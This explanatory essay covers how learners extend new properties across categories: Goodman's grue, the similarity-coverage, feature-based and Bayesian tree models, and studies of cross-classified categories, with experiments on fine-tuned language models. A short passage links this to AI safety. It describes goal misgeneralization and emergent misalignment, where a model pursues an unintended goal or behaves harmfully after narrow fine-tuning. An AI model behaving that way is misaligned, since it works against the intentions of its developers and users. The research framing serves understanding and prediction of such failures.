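# How the categories a model learns determine which properties it generalizes to new cases

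## Categories, properties and what it means to generalize

Property induction is the extension of a newly learned property from some things to others when logic does not require it. Suppose a zoologist reports that robins have a hormone called T9. Someone who has never heard of T9 will probably guess that sparrows have it too, will be less sure about whales, and will not consider chairs at all. These guesses rely on the listener's existing sense of which things go together, and for what purposes. Psychologists have asked people to make guesses like these since the 1970s to find out how they organise what they know. Computer scientists now put the same questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text. They do so partly for theoretical reasons and partly because developers train a model on a limited set of cases, and the model can then apply what it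 learned to cases that nobody chose.

A *category* is a set of things that a learner treats as alike when making some inference. A bat and a swallow belong in the same category for inferring what eats flying insects, but not for inferring what lays eggs. A *taxonomy* is a set of nested categories, with robin inside bird and bird inside animal. A *property* is anything that can be true of a thing, such as having a hormone, being worth pursuing, or being something one ought to treat gently. Goals and values can therefore be described in terms of properties. For example, an agent that collects coins treats being worth collecting as a property of coins.

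Generalizing from robins to sparrows moves between categories at the same level of a taxonomy, while *property inheritance* moves down from a category to its members. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) gives an example: if dogs have the T9 hormone, corgis presumably have it too. This would be deduction if the premise were "all dogs have T9 without exception". But "dogs have T9", like "birds fly", allows exceptions, and people treat it that way. As the paper describes, the psychologist Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people extended a new property from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that penguins are birds. If they had reasoned purely by deduction from category membership, they would have treated robins and penguins alike.

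Psychologists usually write such inferences as short arguments. *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) quotes a standard example: robins have sesamoid bones, therefore all birds have sesamoid bones. The argument isn't deductively valid, so experimenters ask how strong it is, meaning how far belief in the premise raises belief in the conclusion. The paper treats this strength as a conditional probability, the probability of the conclusion given the premise. This probability is 1 for a valid deduction and below 1 for an induction.

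If an experimenter says that robins can fly and asks whether sparrows can too, the answer shows only what the person already knew. So researchers use properties nobody has prior knowledge of, often with invented words, such as robins "can dax", dogs "are daxable" or cats "have feps". This precaution matters even more for language models, because their training text contains most of the familiar facts about birds. The wording can still carry hints (a "hormone" suggests a living thing, which is part of why it seems absurd to say a chair has one), so it helps to check whether it affects the answers. Rodriguez and colleagues swapped "daxable" for "feps" in half of their questions to four language models, and the share of answers that agreed with category membership changed by no more than one percentage point.

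### Goodman's puzzle

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a reason to think that evidence alone, however much there is, cannot settle which things share a property, and that prior categories are still needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry begins with a simpler contrast. One piece of copper that conducts electricity is some evidence that all copper does, but one man in a room who is a third son is no evidence that every man there is. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so the form cannot explain why only the first works.

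A gemologist who has examined many emeralds before some future time *t*, and found every one green, seems to have evidence for the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman introduced a new predicate, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before *t*.

Every emerald in the notebook meets the first half of that definition, so every green emerald on record is also grue. If each instance of a hypothesis adds to its support, the notebook supports "all emeralds are grue" as much as it supports "all emeralds are green". But the two hypotheses make different predictions about an emerald first examined after *t*. The green hypothesis predicts that it will be green, while the grue hypothesis predicts that it will be grue, which for that emerald means blue. The same evidence therefore supports two predictions that cannot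 both be true. The grue hypothesis doesn't require any emerald to change colour, only that the ones nobody has examined yet are blue. Similar hypotheses can be made with other dates and colours, so the number of rivals has no limit.

The obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a time and the meaning of "green" does not. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. Suppose "bleen" means blue if someone examines the thing before *t*, and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if someone examines it before *t*, and bleen if not", so in that language the definition of "green" mentions a time. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so no rule about the form of definitions can favor one over the other. Richard Swinburne, another philosopher, tried to distinguish them by arguing that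 a person can tell whether a stone is green without knowing the date, but cannot tell whether it is grue. That is a better reply, but it relies on what human observers can detect rather than on the emeralds themselves.

Goodman's own answer also depends on the people making the inference. People have long used "green" in predictions and have never used "grue", so "green" is, in his term, better *entrenched*. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better entrenched predicate wins. A hypothesis is "projectible", or fit to extend to new cases, if it has some supporting instances and no counterexamples, still has unexamined cases to cover, and beats all its rivals in this way. This seems right as a description of what people do, but it is less satisfying as an explanation of why the practice succeeds. Massimi (2014), in *Natural Kinds and Naturalised Kantianism*,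 objects that induction has shaky foundations if it rests only on how ingrained our labels are.

W. V. Quine offered a further explanation in his essay "Natural Kinds". People extend properties across things that strike them as similar, and green emeralds resemble one another more than grue emeralds do. According to Khalidi's summary in *Naturalizing Kinds*, Quine held that kinds are sets of similar things and that the sense of similarity starts out as an innate "quality spacing" common to the human species. In Quine's example, quoted in the article *Natural kind*, an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without such a spacing, the animal could never form a habit, since every new stimulus would be equally like and unlike the old one. Quine suggested, in a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes*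 (2012), that the spacing tends to give right answers because of natural selection. He also thought that a person's standards of similarity change and multiply with age, and that science replaces some of them; colour, for instance, dominates the innate spacing but counts for little in physics.

Quine conceded that he could not define similarity or kind precisely, but the lesson applies to any system that learns from examples. A finite set of examples always fits many rules, so how the learner already groups things has to determine which rule it adopts.

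### Representations, features and training

In a neural network, that prior arrangement consists of numbers. A network uses a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output through successive layers of arithmetic. At each layer, the input takes the form of a list of numbers, which is the network's *representation* of the input at that layer. One can treat this list as a point in a space, or as an arrow (a vector) from the origin to that point. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the comparison works.

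Let the representation of robin be (4, 3), sparrow (3, 4) and chair (3, −4). The usual measure of likeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two arrows. To compute it, multiply the lists entry by entry, add the results, and divide by the product of the two arrows' lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (|a| × |b|)

Each of these three arrows has length 5. For robin and sparrow, the sum is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, and the cosine is 24 / 25 = 0.96, so the arrows point in nearly the same direction. For robin and chair, the sum is 4×3 − 3×4 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the arrows are at right angles. The cosine doesn't depend on the arrows' lengths, so if sparrow were (6, 8), its cosine with robin would still be 0.96.

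A *feature* is a direction in this space that corresponds to something the network distinguishes. Suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for being a bird. Multiplying and adding as before gives the amount of that feature in each representation: 4.8 for robin, 5 for sparrow and −1.4 for chair. The amount depends on both numbers in the representation. The first number alone can't identify a bird, for example, because it is the same for sparrow and chair. Researchers therefore need special methods to find features, since they can't read them off the individual numbers.

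Rodriguez and colleagues report some cosines from a real vector space. It has 49 dimensions, and its makers fitted it to human judgements about which of three objects is the odd one out, so it approximates what people find similar and does not come from inside a language model. The vector for "bird" is the average over individual birds. The results keep apart two ideas that are easy to run together:

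| Compared with "bird" | Is it a bird? | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle | Yes | 0.95 |
| Bee | No | 0.92 |
| Pelican | Yes | 0.90 |
| Gazelle | No | 0.87 |
| Penguin | Yes | 0.82 |
| Cabinet | No | 0.08 |

A bee is more similar to "bird" than a penguin is, but a penguin is a bird and a bee is not. A learner that knows birds have the made-up property "daxable" will extend it more readily to the bee if it generalizes by similarity, and more readily to the penguin if it generalizes by taxonomy.

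Several classifications can also apply to the same thing, and then the learner has to choose. In an example from John Stuart Mill that Khalidi cites, a zoologist sorts fossils into families that match those of living species, while a geologist sorts the same fossils by period. The two sortings support good inferences about different properties. Some philosophers hold that genuine natural kinds never cut across one another and always form a hierarchy, like genera and species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) entry, John Dupré denies this and maintains that there are countless legitimate ways to divide up the world, depending on what one wants to know.

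Networks acquire their representations in training. *Pre-training* is the long first stage, in which a language model predicts missing or upcoming words across an enormous body of text, and its parameters are adjusted slightly after each batch to reduce its errors. Nobody gives the model a list of categories at this stage. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, with the same kind of adjustment.

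Misra and colleagues fine-tuned three pre-trained models in two stages. They first trained each model to label sentences such as "a cat has fur" as true or false. The test sentences involved properties that had not appeared in this training, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in pre-training. The researchers then adjusted a model's parameters until it labelled "a robin can dax" as true, froze it, and measured the probability it assigned to the same claim about other birds and about animals such as zebras. They reset the parameters after each trial so that one invented fact could not affect the next test.

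The two-number vectors show why such an adjustment would also affect sparrows. Suppose a network scores "can dax" by multiplying each number in a thing's representation by a weight and adding the results, and that both weights start at zero. Training on robin moves the weights in the direction of robin's representation, say to (0.4, 0.3). Robin's score rises from 0 to 2.5, sparrow's rises to 2.4, which is 96 percent as much, and chair's stays at 0. Sparrow's score rises even though no example mentioned sparrows, because its existing representation is similar to robin's. Real fine-tuning is more complicated because it usually changes parameters in every layer, so the representations also change as the model learns.

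### An argument for predicting what will spread

If new facts travel along old representations, then someone who inspects the representations first might be able to say where a lesson will go. The hope for AI safety is that this holds for more than facts. Put as an argument, it has four premises, the fourth drawn from the first three:

1. A trained model has categories that researchers can measure before any further training.
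2. A property that the model then learns on some cases spreads along those categories.
3. Goals, values and dispositions spread as other properties do.
4. So categories measured beforehand predict where goals and values will spread.

The word "before" in the first premise matters because fine-tuning can alter representations. A category that researchers find only afterwards may be a product of the fine-tuning, in which case it would not help with forecasting. The dax experiment addresses premise 2 for simple facts. The premise leaves open what "along" means, and the bee and penguin examples show that similarity and taxonomy can give different forecasts from the same starting point. Where classifications cross, as with Mill's fossils, a forecaster also needs to know which one the model will use.

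Premise 3 requires the largest step, from properties that a model affirms or denies, such as whether a robin "can dax", to goals, which show in what a system does. Even so, the grue problem has a close counterpart for goals. If an agent is rewarded for collecting yellow coins, its evidence fits "coins are worth collecting" and "yellow things are worth collecting" equally well, and its training doesn't determine which to apply in a room with silver coins and yellow bricks. Researchers call it *goal misgeneralization* when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. A related case in language models is *emergent misalignment*, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow domain. If premise 4 holds, a developer could measure how a model groups coins and yellow things, or bad code and bad advice, and predict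 before fine-tuning which of them it will affect.

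## How people extend a new property from one kind to another

In 1969 Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed that people keep a taxonomy in memory and use it to look up properties. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic, in *Semantic Memory Redux*, describe the idea as a network of labelled links. "Is a" links connect Airedale to dog, dog to mammal, and mammal to animal. Other types of link attach properties, such as "has" from dog to legs and "can" from animal to breathe. Each fact appears only once, at the highest level where it holds. People can therefore work out that Airedales breathe by following the links from Airedale up to animal, without having memorised that fact.

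In this arrangement, someone who learns that dogs have the T9 hormone attaches T9 to "dog", and every kind of dog inherits it. The network can also hold exceptions, such as "penguins do not fly", which override facts attached higher up. Murphy and colleagues illustrate inheritance with an invented breed, the muffelet. Someone told that a friend has a muffelet, a new breed of dog, will assume that it has four legs and probably barks, and won't be puzzled to hear that it chewed the friend's slippers. The person has no list of muffelet features to compare with anything, so the inference seems to rely on the category "dog".

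Collins and Quillian's main evidence came from timing people. If following a link takes time, then

response time = base time + (time per link) × (number of links)

and people should confirm that an Airedale is a dog faster than they confirm that it is an animal. Collins and Quillian found this "distance effect", but other researchers often failed to find it or doubted that links explained it. Familiar animals make the question hard to settle, because experimenters can't control what people have already learned about them. Someone who knows a lot about killer whales may have memorised that they breathe air, which provides a shortcut past the network, while hardly anyone has memorised the same fact about robins.

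Murphy and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching people hierarchies that they could not have met before. In the first experiment, people studied coloured shapes whose features formed a hidden hierarchy; for example, every brown shape was large. In the second they learned nested categories of artificial bugs, and in the third a tree of new categories. None of these three experiments produced the results the network predicts. The distance effect appeared only in a fourth, where people memorised the hierarchy as pairs of made-up category names. The researchers conclude that people can store a hierarchy and reason their way up it, but that they find this difficult and avoid it whenever possible. People had only one laboratory session to learn these hierarchies, compared with a lifetime of hearing about birds and dogs, and they were never asked to extend a new property. But the conditions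 were about as favourable to a stored hierarchy as an experimenter could make them.

The network has a rule for passing a property down from birds to robins but none for passing it across from robins to sparrows, since neither of those lies above the other. In 1975, Lance Rips studied this sideways case by asking people to imagine an island where one species had caught a new disease, and to estimate what proportion of each other species had it. The estimates rose with the similarity between the two species. They also rose with the *typicality* of the infected species, meaning how good an example of its category people consider it. People expected the disease to spread more from robins to ducks than from ducks to robins, which similarity alone could explain only if it were stronger in one direction than the other.

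### Similarity and coverage

In 1990 Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, in *Category-based induction*, put similarity and taxonomy into one formula, which psychologists call the similarity-coverage model:

strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and researchers choose the value that best fits people's answers. The first term is the similarity between the conclusion and its most similar premise. To calculate coverage, researchers take the smallest category that contains all the premises and the conclusion, measure how similar each member of that category is to its most similar premise, and average these similarities. Coverage is high when every member of the category is similar to at least one premise.

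Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only mammals are horses, rhinos, squirrels and mice. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself. Horses and rhinos have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, as do squirrels and mice, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.2. In the argument "Horses and rhinos have property X, therefore all mammals have X", the similarities of the four mammals to their closest premises are 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, which average to a coverage of 0.6. If the premises are about horses and squirrels instead, the similarities are 1, 0.6, 1 and 0.6, and the coverage is 0.8. When the conclusion is about the whole category, both terms of the formula equal the coverage, so the strengths of the two arguments are also 0.6 and 0.8, whatever α is.

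People's judgements follow the same pattern. In an example from *Structured Statistical Models of Inductive Reasoning* (Kemp and Tenenbaum, 2009), the premises "seals" and "squirrels" support a conclusion about all mammals better than "horses" and "rhinos" do. This is the *diversity effect*, in which varied premises make an argument stronger. Coverage also explains the *typicality effect*, in which "horses have X" supports "all mammals have X" better than "seals have X" does, since more mammals closely resemble a horse. The two effects can conflict, as with seals and squirrels, which are a diverse pair but not very typical mammals. A formula yields a number in such cases, whereas a list of effects can't settle which should win. Rips's asymmetry follows too. The similarity term for robins and ducks is the same in both directions, but robins cover the category of birds better, so an argument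 from robins to ducks is stronger than the reverse.

The model also reproduces a mistake people make. They tend to find "robins have sesamoid bones, therefore all birds have them" more convincing than "robins have sesamoid bones, therefore ostriches have them". But ostriches are birds, so the conclusion about ostriches must be at least as probable. In the model, the strength of the argument about all birds is how well robins cover the birds. The strength of the argument about ostriches is a weighted average of that coverage and the similarity of robins to ostriches. Robins resemble ostriches less than they resemble most birds, so the average is lower for any α above zero. Predicting this mistake is better evidence for the model than predicting sensible answers, which almost any theory of reasoning does.

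Extra evidence can also weaken an argument. Sloman and Wisniewski (1992), in *Extending the Domain of a Feature-based Model of Property Induction*, report that psychology students preferred, on average, "flies have X, therefore bees have X" to "flies and aardvarks have X, therefore bees have X". Psychologists call this *non-monotonicity*. The smallest category that contains flies and bees is insects. Adding aardvarks broadens the category to animals, which flies and aardvarks cover poorly. If α is 0.5, the similarity of flies to bees is 0.6, and adding aardvarks lowers coverage from 0.5 to 0.3, then the argument's strength drops from 0.55 to 0.45. Flies are still the closest premise to bees, so the similarity term doesn't change, and the whole drop comes from the broader category. This effect is the clearest sign in this literature that people think about which category a set of examples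 belongs to.

Kemp and Tenenbaum, however, found a flaw in coverage. They told 20 people that certain kinds of Native American artifact lie under some large American cities, and asked them to rank arguments about where else each kind would be found. By the coverage formula, Denver, Durham and Seattle are better evidence about all large cities than Boston, Orlando and San Francisco are. Yet the second set seems like better evidence, since it reaches the edges of the country and the first leaves much of the edge out. The formula cannot distinguish premises that surround a category from premises in the middle of it, because either can leave every member close to some premise. Kemp and Tenenbaum predicted people's rankings well by using the same similarity figures in a different formula, so the fault lay in the definition of coverage.

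### Features without categories

Steven Sloman developed a rival in the early 1990s that uses no categories above the ones named in the argument. *A Relevance Theory of Induction* counts both it and the similarity-coverage model among the most influential models of induction. Sloman's model is a very small neural network. Each kind of animal is a list of features, each feature has a weight that connects it to the new property, and all the weights start at zero. Learning a premise raises the weights of the features that the premise animal has. To test a conclusion, the network adds up the weights of the conclusion animal's features and scales the total:

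strength = W · F(C) / |F(C)|²

W is the list of weights, F(C) is the feature list of the conclusion animal, the dot stands for the multiply-and-add step of the cosine formula, and |F(C)| is again a length. If every feature is either present (1) or absent (0), the squared length is the number of features the animal has, so with a single premise, the strength is the share of the conclusion animal's features that the premise animal also has. The property spreads because the two animals use some of the same weights, which is also why training on robin raised the score of sparrow in the earlier two-number network.

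When a further premise P arrives, the weight of each feature changes according to

new wᵢ = wᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) × (1 − a(P)) × fᵢ(P)

where fᵢ(P) is 1 if P has the feature and 0 if it lacks it, and a(P) is the strength with which the network already expects P to have the property. A premise that the network expected therefore teaches it little, and this produces the diversity effect without any appeal to a taxonomy. Suppose that robins and sparrows both have the features *feathers*, *flies* and *sings*, that penguins have *feathers*, *large* and *swims*, and that hawks have *feathers*, *flies*, *large* and *hooked beak*. After the premise that robins have X, the weights of *feathers*, *flies* and *sings* are 1. Hawks have two of those features out of four, so the argument from robins to hawks has a strength of 0.5. Adding sparrows changes nothing, because the network already expected sparrows to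 have X with full strength. Penguins come as more of a surprise. Only one of their three features has a weight, so a(P) is 1/3, and the weight of *large* rises from 0 to 2/3. The strength for hawks becomes (1 + 1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.67. Real subjects likewise find that robins and penguins together make a better case about hawks than robins and sparrows do.

Dividing by the conclusion's features makes an argument's strength depend on its direction. If people know ten features of tigers and eight of buffaloes, and six are common to both, then an argument from tigers to buffaloes has a strength of 6/8 = 0.75, while the reverse has 6/10 = 0.6. People do often judge the argument from tigers to buffaloes to be stronger, and according to Sloman and Wisniewski, people's feature ratings do make tigers the richer concept. The similarity-coverage model explains asymmetries by how typical the premise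 is, while Sloman's model explains them by how much people know about the conclusion. The two explanations can lead to different predictions, since a familiar animal may be an atypical member of its category.

Sloman found that the model accounted for 11 of the 12 effects then known. With a single adjustable number, its predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.96, 0.97, 0.59, 0.83 and 0.77 on five sets of ratings. Sloman and Wisniewski then extended it to familiar properties that people cannot explain. Forty-eight students rated arguments such as "Collies hate salted peanuts, so Siamese cats hate them too" and tried to explain each statement. They rated arguments as stronger when the two kinds were more similar. This correlation was about the same whether the students could explain the properties (0.40) or could not (0.43), after controlling for how likely people thought each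 conclusion was beforehand.

The model failed to predict one effect, non-monotonicity. Its update rule can never lower a weight, so adding aardvarks as a premise cannot weaken the argument from flies to bees. Sloman and Wisniewski suggest letting the weights decay a little with each new premise. The weights learned from flies would then shrink as the model learned about aardvarks, which share too few features with bees to make up the loss. That would work for this example, but it looks ad hoc.

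### Birds, robins and penguins

These results concern inferences from one kind to another, where people have to guess because category membership doesn't settle the answer. In inheritance, people infer that members of a category have a property that the whole category has, so knowing that something is a member should be enough. But, as described earlier, people in Sloman's 1998 experiments were more willing to extend a property of all birds to robins than to penguins, even though they agreed that both were birds.

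In Collins and Quillian's network, robin and penguin are each one "is a" link below bird, so a property attached to bird should reach both equally. Stored exceptions can't directly explain a difference between the two, because a person may have learned that penguins don't fly but can't have learned whether they have a property that an experimenter has just invented. Sloman also found that people trust a premise about a more specific category over one about a more general category, so that "birds have X" supports "robins have X" better than "animals have X" does, even though both arguments are certain in a strict hierarchy. As Rodriguez and colleagues report, Sloman concluded that people may not consult a stored taxonomy at all and may only compute how similar the two categories are. This usually gives the same answer as inheritance, because the members of a category usually resemble it.

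People could still be reasoning from a taxonomy if they treat its inferences as probable rather than certain. "Birds have X" allows exceptions, and penguins are known to lack some properties that other birds have. Someone who knows this has good reason to be less sure that penguins share a new property, even one unrelated to flight. On this account, people do use the fact that penguins are birds, but they adjust for what else they know.

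Some evidence on this comes from a related effect, in which people judge "Chinese apples are sweet" less likely to be true than "apples are sweet", even though Chinese apples should inherit the property from apples. Jönsson and Hampton reproduced this effect and found that its size depended on how typical the added word was of the category. They then asked people to justify their answers. Some reasons concerned what a speaker would imply by adding the word, others drew on knowledge of the subtype, and others expressed doubt about whether the subtype inherits the property. A person who only compared features would have no reason for this last kind of doubt. But people's explanations of their own judgements are weak evidence of how they reached them, and the first two kinds of reason are compatible with either theory.

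The muffelet example is a better argument for the category account, since nobody can compute the similarity of dogs to an animal known only by name. Defenders of Sloman's similarity account can reply that the words "a kind of dog" may lead a listener to fill in the features of an ordinary dog and then compare the two as usual. But this makes the two theories hard to tell apart, because the similarity account now depends on category membership to supply the features. Murphy and colleagues think that people use both processes in various combinations, which seems the most reasonable reading of a long and inconclusive debate. Rodriguez and colleagues found a similar mixture in language models. Sloman's experiments do rule out a purely taxonomic account, in which only category membership matters.

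### A tree that sets probabilities

Kemp and Tenenbaum built a model in which a taxonomy makes some patterns more probable than others and forbids none. Their starting point is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Take four species: cheetahs, lions, gorillas and monkeys. A new property could belong to any combination of them, which makes 16 possibilities, and the reasoner gives each one a prior probability before seeing any evidence. Combinations that treat cheetahs and lions alike, and gorillas and monkeys alike, get more. The reasoner then learns that cheetahs have the property and monkeys do not. Four possibilities survive, with these prior probabilities in Kemp and Tenenbaum's example:

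| Species with the property | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| Cheetahs only | 0.05 |
| Cheetahs and gorillas | 0.01 |
| Cheetahs and lions | 0.08 |
| Cheetahs, lions and gorillas | 0.05 |

The four add up to 0.19, and lions have the property in the last two, which add up to 0.13. The probability that lions have it is therefore 0.13 / 0.19, or 0.68. The same calculation for gorillas gives 0.32.

The model's psychological assumptions are all in the prior. A prior for 50 species would need 2⁵⁰ numbers, too many to list by hand, so Kemp and Tenenbaum generate it from a tree with the species at the tips of the branches. Each species gets a score from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with an average of zero. The scores are linked by *covariances*, which measure how far two scores tend to rise and fall together. Species close together in the tree have high covariances, so their scores are usually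 similar. A species has the property if its score is above zero. Properties generated this way vary smoothly over the tree, so neighbours tend to share them. But distant species sometimes share a property too, as in convergent evolution, and a penguin can lack a property that the birds around it have.

Diversity follows from the covariances alone. Let each species have a covariance of 1 with itself, 0.6 with a species in the same category and 0.2 with a species in a different one. Two premise species turn out to have scores of 1, and the task is to find the expected score of an item in a third category. The best estimate is a weighted sum of what the premises contribute, and the weights must be consistent with the premises themselves. If both premises come from one category, each gets a weight *w* for which *w* × 1 + *w* × 0.6 = 1, so *w* = 1/1.6. The new item has a covariance of 0.2 with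 each premise, and its expected score is

(0.2 + 0.2) / 1.6 = 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25

If the premises come from two different categories, the covariance between them is 0.2, *w* = 1/1.2, and the expected score is

(0.2 + 0.2) / 1.2 = 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.33

One premise alone would give 0.2. A second premise from the same category adds 0.05, and one from a different category adds 0.13. The new item is equally related to each premise in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how the premises relate to each other. Two closely related species tend to have similar scores anyway, so the second adds little evidence beyond the first.

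The full model uses only whether a species has the property, not an exact score. With the same covariances, the probability that the new item has the property is 0.5 before any evidence, 0.56 after one premise, 0.59 after two premises from one category and 0.61 after two from different categories. The order is the same as with exact scores, but the gaps are smaller.

To test the model, Kemp and Tenenbaum used a computer program to build a tree from people's ratings of 50 species on 85 features, such as "is gray" and "lives in water". They then used the model to predict how people in the 1990 experiments of Osherson and colleagues had ranked arguments about whether a species "requires biotin for hemoglobin synthesis", an unfamiliar property. One set had 36 arguments with conclusions about horses, and the other had 45 with conclusions about all mammals. The numbers are correlations between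 each model's predictions and people's average rankings.

| Model | Horses | All mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with smoothly varying properties | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Two-dimensional map of species, same smoothness | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Strict tree, each property splitting it at one branch | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Covariances taken straight from the 85 features | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Similarity-coverage, similarity from the 85 features | 0.75 | 0.79 |
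| Similarity-coverage, similarity rated by people | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Several of these models predict the horse arguments about equally well, so the arguments about all mammals, where diversity matters most, distinguish the models better. The map fails on these arguments because it distorts the distances between groups. Hoofed animals, primates and rodents are about equally different from one another, and sea mammals are far from all three. A tree can represent this, but a flat map has to place one of the three groups between the other two. It places primates in the middle, which makes squirrels, gorillas and seals a less diverse set than people take them to be. The strict tree has the right structure but is too rigid. It treats gorillas, mice and seals as no better evidence about mammals than horses, dolphins and seals, because each set is compatible with exactly ten of the properties the tree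 allows.

A tree also corrects for noise in what people know about animals. In the raw ratings, horses and rhinos share so few features that the hoofed animals hardly appear as a group. A model that uses those ratings directly therefore underrates the argument that horses have a property because gorillas and rhinos have it. Fitting a tree to the ratings makes the hoofed animals easier to distinguish as a group.

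The last row of the table shows that the older similarity-coverage model does nearly as well as the tree when the input is people's own similarity ratings, which limits how much one can conclude. Kemp and Tenenbaum reply that such ratings already contain most of the knowledge that a theory of induction ought to explain, and they are right that it is fairer to compare the models when all of them get the same 85 features. Even so, the tree's advantage in that comparison comes partly from recovering the groups that people already had in mind when they rated similarity.

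The tree model also makes some wrong predictions. Covariance is symmetric, so the model predicts that an argument from tigers to buffaloes is exactly as strong as its reverse, which contradicts the evidence of Rips and of Sloman and Wisniewski. The model also has trouble with non-monotonicity, where an added premise weakens an argument. If flies and bees have a covariance of 0.6, and aardvarks have a covariance of 0.2 with each, then adding aardvarks to flies as a premise raises the expected score for bees from 0.6 to 0.67, when it should fall. Kemp and Tenenbaum take "all mammals" to mean every mammal in the data. If "birds have X" meant every bird, penguins would have X with a probability of 1, so to fit Sloman's result the premise has to mean something weaker, perhaps that most birds have X.

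A good fit also doesn't show that people store a tree in their heads. Someone who stored only features could make much the same guesses, if those features happened to cluster as the branches of a tree do. Kemp and Tenenbaum don't claim that their equations describe the steps people go through, or suggest that anyone sorts through thousands of possible properties before guessing about a horse. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Murphy and colleagues, whose subjects mostly failed to use a hierarchy even after learning one.

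For predicting those guesses, the covariances matter more than how a mind represents them. Kemp and Tenenbaum took the covariances from a biological taxonomy because the properties in these experiments sounded biological and people knew nothing else about them. For a disease that predators catch from their prey, Kemp and Tenenbaum use a food web instead.

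## How people choose between competing classifications

A food web and a taxonomy group the same animals in different ways, so someone who knows both still has to decide which to use when generalizing a new property. Murphy and Ross (1999), in *Induction with cross-classified categories*, illustrate the same problem with a bagel, which is both a bread and a breakfast food. These two categories *cross-cut* each other, which means they overlap but neither contains the other. Garlic bread is a bread but not a breakfast food, and bacon is a breakfast food but not a bread. This can't happen within a taxonomy, where any two categories are either nested or separate.

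People readily use both taxonomic and situational categories. Ross and Murphy (1999), in *Food for thought*, asked people which categories various foods belong to. About 50 percent of the answers were taxonomic, such as "grain", and 42 percent described situations, such as "eaten for breakfast". People used the taxonomic categories to infer a food's biochemistry and the situational ones to infer the occasions for eating it. Someone who hears that bagels contain an unfamiliar enzyme should therefore expect to find it in crackers. If they hear that a foreign village eats bagels at a dawn ceremony, they might expect the villagers to eat bacon there too. Murphy and Ross also found some evidence that people combine the two categories when making a prediction about a single food.

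### Anatomy, behaviour and disease

Heit and Rubinstein (1994), in *Similarity and property effects in inductive reasoning*, tested whether the kind of property determines which similarity people rely on. They told people that one category of animal had a property and asked how probable it was that another category had it. Some properties were anatomical, such as having a liver with two chambers that act as one, and others were behavioural, such as travelling in a zig-zag. Some pairs of animals had similar bodies, such as sparrows and hawks, and others behaved similarly, such as tigers and hawks, which both hunt. People extended anatomical properties to hawks more readily from sparrows than from tigers, and the reverse was true of behavioural properties. A single similarity score for each pair cannot produce both results, so the similarity-coverage formula needs a separate set of similarities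 for each kind of property.

In a third experiment, people rated how similar the animals were in anatomy and in behaviour. Both ratings helped predict inferences about behaviour, so people were not simply switching from one classification to the other. Using both makes sense because an animal's body limits what it can do.

Most of the people in such experiments have been American students, who know little about wild animals. In 1997, López, Atran and colleagues compared students at the University of Michigan with Itza' Maya, who farm and hunt in the rainforest of Guatemala. Each person first sorted cards of local mammals into natural groups, and the researchers used each population's sorting to measure similarity. They then asked questions such as this: if wolves and deer on an island have one disease, and wolves and coyotes there have another, which disease do all the island's other mammals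 have? The diversity effect favours the disease of wolves and deer. *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, by Coley, Shafto and colleagues, reports that the students chose the more diverse pair 96 percent of the time and the Itza' only 38 percent.

The Itza' did understand the value of a varied sample. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) reports that when asked how to check several bags of corn before buying them, the Itza' preferred to see one cob from each of two bags rather than two cobs from the same bag. On the disease questions, they thought about how an illness would spread. One woman chose the disease of rats and pocket mice over the disease of tapirs and squirrels. She explained that rats and mice are close companions, whereas tapirs and squirrels would probably have needed a bat to bite them to catch the same disease.

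Some Americans reason this way too. In *Expertise and category-based induction*, Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000) described two new diseases, each affecting a different pair of trees, and asked three types of tree expert which disease would affect more other kinds of tree. In early results reported by Coley, Medin and colleagues, taxonomists chose the more diverse pair 86 percent of the time, landscapers 71 percent and park maintenance workers 27 percent. Almost all the maintenance workers chose a disease of two birches over a disease of a pine and a willow, often reasoning that birches fall ill easily and grow everywhere, so the disease would have more chances to spread. All three groups knew a great deal about trees, so expertise alone doesn't turn people away from taxonomy. Their type of work with trees may matter more, although the taxonomists and landscapers also tended to have more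 formal education.

A new disease is a poor blank property, because the word "disease" already suggests contagion. Shafto and Coley addressed this in 2003 by asking commercial fishermen and students about either "a disease called theta" or "a property called theta". They named two sea creatures that had theta and asked which others would have it. The students relied on taxonomy in both cases. The fishermen relied on it for the property, but they extended the disease more often than average to the infected creatures' predators, and not to their prey.

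Fishermen differ from students in age and education as well as in what they know about fish, so Stepanova and Coley studied only undergraduates, 186 of them, and varied the subject instead. Some students reasoned about animals and others about alcoholic drinks, which undergraduates have experience with and theories about. Students gave more causal explanations for drinks when the question was about getting sick than when it was about an unknown chemical, but the same change of property made no difference for animals. The students adapted their reasoning to the property only when they knew enough about the subject to have an alternative to the taxonomy.

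### Different structures for different properties

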